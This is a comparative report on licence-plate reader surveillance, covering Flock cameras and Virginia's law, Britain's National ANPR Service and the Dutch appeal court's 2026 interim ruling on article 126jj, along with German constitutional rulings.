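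Oklahoma law permits plate readers only for checking whether cars are insured, says Tom Gann, a state legislator, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Studies License Plate Readers Impact on Privacy* (2025). Police need a warrant, a subpoena or a court order to get plate data from the state's toll roads. Yet cities have bought Flock cameras, and deputies search their data freely. By September 2024, two years before Hill's ruling, a state court had excluded plate-reader evidence in a case that Gann expected to be the first of many.

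Virginia's statute has stricter terms than California's, but Norfolk's experience with it is discouraging. Officers must now enter a case or call number and a few words about their suspicion. The city's representative admitted that nobody checks whether the numbers are real, because there are too many entries. Two Norfolk officials disagreed under oath about whether officers could still use the system for purposes the law does not list. Before the law took effect, one officer had repeatedly given "protestor identification" as the reason for a search, and no supervisor had asked why. The department has discovered two cases of misuse, neither through an audit.

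### Cities that have left

More than 100 local governments have paused or ended Flock contracts, according to a count by the volunteer mapping project DeFlock that Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026) cites from Wired. That is under 2% of the 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates. Some of the paused contracts may resume, and the count comes from opponents of the cameras, who have a strong incentive to look for pauses and cancellations. But it includes large customers such as San Diego, which had about 500 cameras.

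Opposition has spread well beyond big cities. In Virginia, it extends from Norfolk and suburban Fairfax County to the small towns of Elkton and Bridgewater (Falayi, 2026, *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back*).

The effect of a cancellation depends on where people drive. Removing Norfolk's own cameras would stop about 90% of the region's reads of Schmidt's car but only 38% of the reads of Arrington's, because most of hers come from cameras Norfolk does not own. A council can also replace Flock with the same surveillance from Motorola or Axon, as Los Angeles may be doing with its trial of Axon cameras.

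### Bans, warrants or regulated use

People who want more than local cancellations disagree about what should replace the present rules. A state ban on plate readers would be the most effective protection and the easiest to enforce, since anyone can see a camera on a pole. But police would lose the cameras' help in solving cases. Nobody has measured well how many cases the cameras help to solve, so supporters and opponents of a ban are both partly guessing. New Hampshire's three-minute rule is a milder alternative to a ban.

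The effect of the warrant requirement that the Institute for Justice wants depends on whether it applies to looking up stored reads or to collecting them. If judges decided that looking up a car's history was a search under the Constitution, police could keep the cameras and apply for a warrant each time, except in emergencies. If they decided that collecting the reads was itself a search, as Schmidt and Arrington argue, Norfolk would have to stop storing reads of ordinary cars, because no judge could find probable cause against every driver who passes. This may make the appeal judges reluctant to go as far as the residents ask, even if they think Davis's test was too strict.

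Requiring a warrant for every search would also change police work more than supporters tend to admit. Norfolk's 230,000 searches in two years average about 315 a day. Even at ten minutes each, the warrant applications would take officers more than 52 hours a day. They would give up most of the searches, some of which were surely useful. A rule could instead require a warrant only for location records more than, say, 24 hours old. Police could still look for a getaway car an hour after a robbery, but they would need a judge's approval to reconstruct three weeks of someone's movements.

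Regulated use, the approach of Virginia and Missouri, places the fewest demands on police. It lets officers decide whether they have a good enough reason to search and relies on audits to catch those who do not. Soyfer and Frommer cite reporting from April 2026 that vague search reasons were still common in Virginia nine months after its law took effect. They are arguing for one side, but the city admits that nobody verifies the case numbers, which supports their point. The 21-day limit is the only part of Virginia's law that works without enforcement, and officers can get round it by downloading the reads.

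## Britain and the Netherlands: national police networks

Every British police force's reads go into one national system, so no town could leave the network as San Diego did. The National ANPR Service receives over 100 million reads a day and keeps them for a year, according to *National ANPR Service*, an official assessment of the system's privacy risks from March 2026. The assessment describes the network as "possibly the largest vehicle surveillance system of its type in the world". Flock's cameras make more reads, about 670 million a day, but the default is to keep them for 30 days. If all Flock's customers kept to that default, they would hold about 20 billion reads at any time, compared with about 36 billion in Britain.

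The network has grown quickly. Humberside Police still give an old figure of about 60 million reads a day, and the contractor NEC advertised more than 85 million in *National ANPR Conference 2022* (2022). By January 2025, over 18,000 cameras were supplying more than 90 million reads a day, according to *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025), an earlier version of the assessment. A year later, Home Office minister Sarah Jones gave a figure of 12,076 camera locations, each of which can have several cameras, in Parallel Parliament's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026).

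The United Kingdom has about 42 million licensed vehicles, so cameras read the average vehicle about 2.4 times a day, and the police hold roughly 870 reads of it. Cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, recorded the two drivers who sued the city about as often, but British police keep the reads 17 times as long. The number of reads varies widely between vehicles, since a delivery van on the motorway may pass dozens of cameras in a day and a village car may pass none.

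### Who can search the reads

British rules sort investigations into three levels: major, serious, and "priority and volume", which covers everyday crime. Most people with access can search only the last 90 days of plate reads. Some staff can search the full year for graver cases, with a senior officer's approval. Under earlier versions of the rules, an inspector reportedly approved searches of the newer reads and a superintendent approved searches of the older ones. The organisation seeking the data approves its own searches, without a judge. Reads more than 90 days old make up three-quarters of the database, so most of the data is kept for a minority of searches.

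Other agencies can also use the police network. In July 2026 the Home Office (2026) added the Insolvency Service, which investigates bankrupts and company directors, to the approved agencies in its national standard. There may be good reasons for this, such as finding a bankrupt's undeclared car, but it goes beyond the purpose of the first cameras on the M1, which was to find stolen cars. The extension apparently needed only a new version of a Home Office document.

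Staff who can search the national system may not audit it, a rule that would have barred the police chief in Braselton, Georgia, from auditing. Police forces also answer a survey twice a year on matters such as whether they have reviewed their cameras and assessed the privacy risks, according to *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard* (2024). The survey does not measure how many of their searches were improper.

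British criminal law is clearer than California's about officers who search for private reasons. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply to someone who uses a valid login for an unauthorised purpose, and prosecutors have charged many officers under it for looking people up in police databases.

### The accuracy the standard requires

Published versions of the national standard have required a fixed camera to capture 98% of the plates that a person could read, and to read 95% of the captured plates correctly. A camera that only just met both requirements would correctly read 93.1% of the plates a person could read, almost exactly the 93% that Flock says it captures accurately. If every camera only just met the standard, 100 million reads a day would include 5 million misreads, though most cameras probably do better. Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner from 2014 to 2020, warned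 of up to 1.2 million misreads a day when the network was less than half its present size.

Software can check most British plates against a fixed format, as it can Brazilian ones. Ordinary plates issued since 2001 have two letters followed by two digits and three letters, though older and personalised plates follow other patterns.

A false alert is also less dangerous in Britain, because most officers do not carry guns. It usually delays the driver by a few minutes. But the police can stop any vehicle on a road without suspicion, so they have less legal reason to check an alert before acting on it.

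Outdated lists caused many errors in the early years. In one British trial, up to 40% of the matches from the vehicle-licensing agency's data were wrong. The error rate fell to 5% with infrared cameras and more frequent data updates. During a larger trial in 2003 and 2004, 23 police forces read about 28 million plates, and 3.9% matched a list, compared with about 0.2% in the Maryland figures. British lists included untaxed and unlicensed vehicles, which are far more common than stolen ones. Officers stopped 180,543 vehicles and made 13,499 arrests, about one for every 13 stops, though the trial had no comparison group.

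### Cloned plates and plates made hard to read

A cloned plate is a copy of another vehicle's registration. Criminals often copy the plate of a car of the same make, model and colour as their own, so that neither a camera system nor an officer looking at the photograph can detect a mismatch. Even software that read every plate correctly would therefore record the wrong car as being at the scene.

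The best figures on number-plate cloning come from penalty notices, because the innocent owner receives the notice and complains. Transport for London cancelled 36,794 notices in 2023 over suspected cloning, 64% more than in 2021. The true number of false records must be higher, because police cameras also record cars with cloned plates that commit no traffic offence, and the innocent owners never see those records.

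Police can look for clones by searching for impossible journeys, the test that would have cleared the men in San Diego. If one plate appears in Leeds and, 40 minutes later, about 200 miles away in Bristol, either one read is wrong or two cars carry the same number. But the test often misses clones, such as one driven only while the real car is parked nearby. Even when the test works, it doesn't show which of the two cars is genuine.

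Other drivers alter their plates so that cameras cannot read them. Some use coatings or raised characters that look normal to a person but reflect infrared light poorly. Fraser Sampson, another former commissioner, has suggested that as many as one driver in 15 may use such methods. This is an estimate, but if it were right and the methods always worked, these plates alone would account for nearly all of the 6.9% failure rate that the standard allows. Better software helps little when the image lacks contrast between the characters and the background, so controls on who may make and sell plates would probably do more.

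### A national database without its own statute

Parliament has never passed a law specifically authorising the national database. The police rely instead on their common-law powers to prevent and detect crime. The Data Protection Act 2018 and the Human Rights Act 1998 limit how they use those powers. A plate number counts as personal data because the police can link it to the vehicle's registered keeper, so they must have a specific purpose for keeping reads, delete them when they are no longer needed and assess high-risk systems before using them.

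The police must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code, a set of principles issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Breaching the code is not in itself an offence, but a court can take a breach into account. In *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016), Porter recalled criticising a perceived lack of openness about the cameras and questioning the legislative framework. But he agreed with the police that the cameras' locations should stay secret.

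Two cases show why the missing statute matters. In 2005 police stopped John Catt, an 80-year-old with no criminal record, after a plate reader flagged his car. Officers had put a marker on it because he attended protests against an arms manufacturer in Brighton. Catt later sued over police records of his protests. Britain's Supreme Court accepted that common-law powers allowed police to keep the records, but in 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping them had violated his right to privacy and expressed concern that their legal basis was vague. The ruling did not cover plate reads.

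The other case concerned live facial recognition in South Wales. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the police because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Plate readers raise similar questions about hot lists and camera sites, which in Britain are mostly covered by official guidance that ministers and police can change without a vote. Judges might be more lenient with plate readers, though, because a plate is less sensitive than a face.

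### The Dutch law of 2019

Dutch police used to have to destroy reads that matched nothing. The justice minister confirmed this in a 2010 parliamentary answer, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, but said that criminal investigations might require keeping them for a time. The bill that followed let police keep all reads, matched or not, for four weeks. Police could compare a particular plate with the stored reads if it could help solve a particular crime, and could also use the reads to find fugitives, according to papers from the Raad van State, which advises the government on bills.

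The law, article 126jj of the Code of Criminal Procedure, has been in force since 2019. A public prosecutor must order each search, and the suspected crime must be serious enough to allow pre-trial detention. Police must blur recognisable people in the stored photographs. An outside firm checks compliance every year, but the audit for 2022 went to the minister only in November 2023 (Officiële bekendmakingen, *Aanbieding Audit 126jj WvSv 2022*, 2023).

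Dutch drivers have several protections that British drivers lack, including a specific statute, a retention period one-thirteenth as long as Britain's, and approval by someone outside the police. But an appeal court has found these protections insufficient.

### What the court in The Hague decided

The foundation Privacy First sued the State and asked the court to declare the article invalid, but Rechtbank Den Haag's *Vonnis van 29 mei 2024* (2024) rejected its claims. In July, Privacy First (2026) told the Court of Appeal that it had changed its demands for the appeal because the legal test for striking down a statute is very hard to meet.

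The Court of Appeal gave an interim judgment on September 29, 2026. It held that the present arrangement falls short of the human right to privacy on two points, according to Privacy First's *Hof Den Haag betwijfelt rechtmatigheid ANPR-cameratoezicht* (2026):

- A court or another sufficiently independent body must approve access to stored reads in advance. A prosecutor does not qualify, because prosecutors take part in the investigation and bring the charges.
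- An independent authority must review the choice of camera sites. It need not be a judge, but its review must be effective and deal with the substance of the choice.

The first point follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on access to phone records in Estonia. The Dutch judges recognised that plate reads differ from phone data in nature and intensity, but still applied similar safeguards to both. The same difference was the main reason the Norfolk residents lost.

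Whoever chooses the camera sites largely decides whose movements the police record. In Birmingham, England, police planned to use counter-terrorism money to install 169 plate readers around two neighbourhoods with large Muslim populations. Councillors had thought the cameras were for ordinary crime prevention. The police halted the project in 2010 after residents found out, and later removed the cameras. An independent reviewer could have asked about the choice of neighbourhoods before police installed any cameras.

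The judges have not yet decided whether storing everybody's reads is necessary, but they found the State's case too weak so far. The State had relied on what legislators expected before the law took effect, reports with few figures, and examples that were "mainly anecdotal". One of the reports was presumably the official evaluation by Van Berkel, Van Uden and De Poot (2021), *Evaluatie ANPR-wetgeving 126jj Wetboek van Strafvordering*. The finding that reads had been decisive in "some cases" did not satisfy the judges, given how many people the police record.

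The judges put seven questions to the State. It must say how often police have used the licence-plate reads, in what kinds of case, and how often the reads made a real contribution. It must separate out the cases that depended on reads that matched nothing when the camera made them. The judges also asked how often police needed data more than seven, ten or fourteen days old, and whether a shorter retention period, with exceptions for serious cases, would be nearly as effective.

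Supporters of plate readers in Oakland and Los Angeles also lack these figures. Suppose Dutch searches followed the pattern Flock reports, with about 90% reaching back no more than a week. The last three weeks of storage would then hold 75% of the reads but be needed for only about 10% of the searches. Judges could use these percentages to weigh what the extra weeks contribute against the number of drivers they affect, though the percentages alone would not settle the matter, because a late search may concern a murder.

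The cameras remain in use. The judgment reported in Crimesite's *Vraagtekens bij grootschalige opslag data kentekencamera's* (2026) does not ban the system, which has at least 1,176 camera sites, according to Dagblad010's *Hof vraagt Staat om uitleg over kentekenherkenning* (2026). Dagblad010 expected a final ruling on October 13, but Auto24's *Массовая слежка за водителями под угрозой* still described the verdict as pending on November 5, so October 13 was probably the date for the next step in the case. Under Dutch procedure, an appeal to the Supreme Court against an interim judgment normally has to wait for the final judgment, and news reports mention no appeal.

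Privacy First, which won the case, believes that parliament must now amend the article. Transport Online's *Hof kritisch over ANPR-camera's* (2026) reports that the fault may lie in the rules or in how the authorities carry them out, so a change of practice might be enough for the camera sites. A change of practice alone seems less likely to fix the problem with access, because the law itself gives that decision to prosecutors.

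### Whether recording a non-match interferes with rights

Almost everyone the cameras record is of no interest to the police. A government could argue that these drivers have lost nothing. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this argument in 2008 for systems that delete non-matches immediately and without trace, holding that such checks did not interfere with drivers' rights.

In December 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reversed its earlier position on plate readers. A motorist had challenged Bavaria's system, which compared passing plates with hot lists and deleted those that didn't match. The judges held that the check interfered with the rights of everyone it covered, including drivers whose plates matched nothing, because the police deliberately check all drivers in order to find a few. The judges also thought that people should be able to travel without the state registering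 them or making them show that they are not wanted.

An interference can still be lawful if the state justifies it. The court required a sufficiently specific reason for the checks and a purpose of considerable weight, such as protecting life or preventing serious crime. It struck down parts of the laws of Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse but did not ban plate readers. Since 2021, German investigators have also been allowed to use the readers to find suspects in serious crimes, but only temporarily and in limited areas.

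If a check that lasts less than a second is an interference, storing the read for four weeks must be one too. The European Court of Human Rights has held for decades that storing information about someone's private life is an interference even if nobody uses the information. Under article 8 of the European Convention, the state must then show that the measure has a basis in law, pursues one of the listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. The Dutch government went through these requirements in the memorandum on its bill, published by Officiële bekendmakingen. It could cite the bill itself as the legal basis and fighting crime as the aim. Necessity is harder to show, because the benefit must be proportionate to the intrusion and there must be no milder measure that would work as well.

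| | Reads that match nothing | Specific statute | Who approves a search of stored reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Kept for a year | No | The police or agency itself |
| Netherlands | Kept for four weeks | Yes | A prosecutor, though the Hague court requires an independent body |
| Germany | Deleted at once | Yes | No stored non-matches to search |
| Virginia | Kept for 21 days | Yes | Usually nobody but the officer |

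This order of questions explains much of the difference from Norfolk. The American judge found no search under the Fourth Amendment, and so did not have to decide whether the city needed the records. European judges readily accept that storing records is an interference, and the dispute is then about whether the police can show they need them. Drivers can still lose under the European approach, but it can force the police to produce figures.

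Britain would face the same test, since it remains a party to the Convention. Its weak points would be the legal basis and how long it stores data. The Dutch government has struggled to justify four weeks of storage with anecdotes, and Britain would need much better evidence to justify 52 weeks.

### Public and commercial ownership

*The Crucial Difference Between Flock Cameras And Plate Readers In Other Countries* (Wieland, 2026) distinguishes state-owned networks abroad from private ones in the United States, even if being watched feels the same. Public ownership removes some of the American problems. No company earns more when a British police force adds a camera to a subscription, and no supplier can sell the national database to other customers.

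Private cameras are also less closely tied to the police. Reads from car parks, shopping centres and councils may be outside the national system, in which case investigators have to request them as they would CCTV footage, according to the College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)*. This takes longer than searching Flock's platform, but the owner can ask why the police want the data.

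Companies still do much of the work. NEC runs the British national service, and Motorola and Axon were among the sponsors of the 2022 police conference on plate readers. A contractor's mistake could expose British plate reads as well, and a national database is a more valuable target for hackers than a single city's. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good security either. The exposed systems in Sheffield and Uzbekistan were publicly owned, as were the hacked cameras in Tehran.

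National ownership also settles the American dispute over sharing, but in a way many Americans would dislike, because the system is designed to let approved agencies search reads from the whole country. After the Texas abortion search, towns in other states could change their sharing settings, an option British towns don't have. If Parliament created a new crime, the police could investigate it using the existing cameras and up to a year of records of journeys people made before the law changed.

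Residents also have fewer ways to resist. American volunteers can map plate readers and take the results to their councils, but British police keep camera locations secret. British campaigners have to persuade Parliament or win in court, which is much harder than winning a council vote. However, a national ruling would cover all police cameras at once, and a force could not avoid it by changing suppliers.
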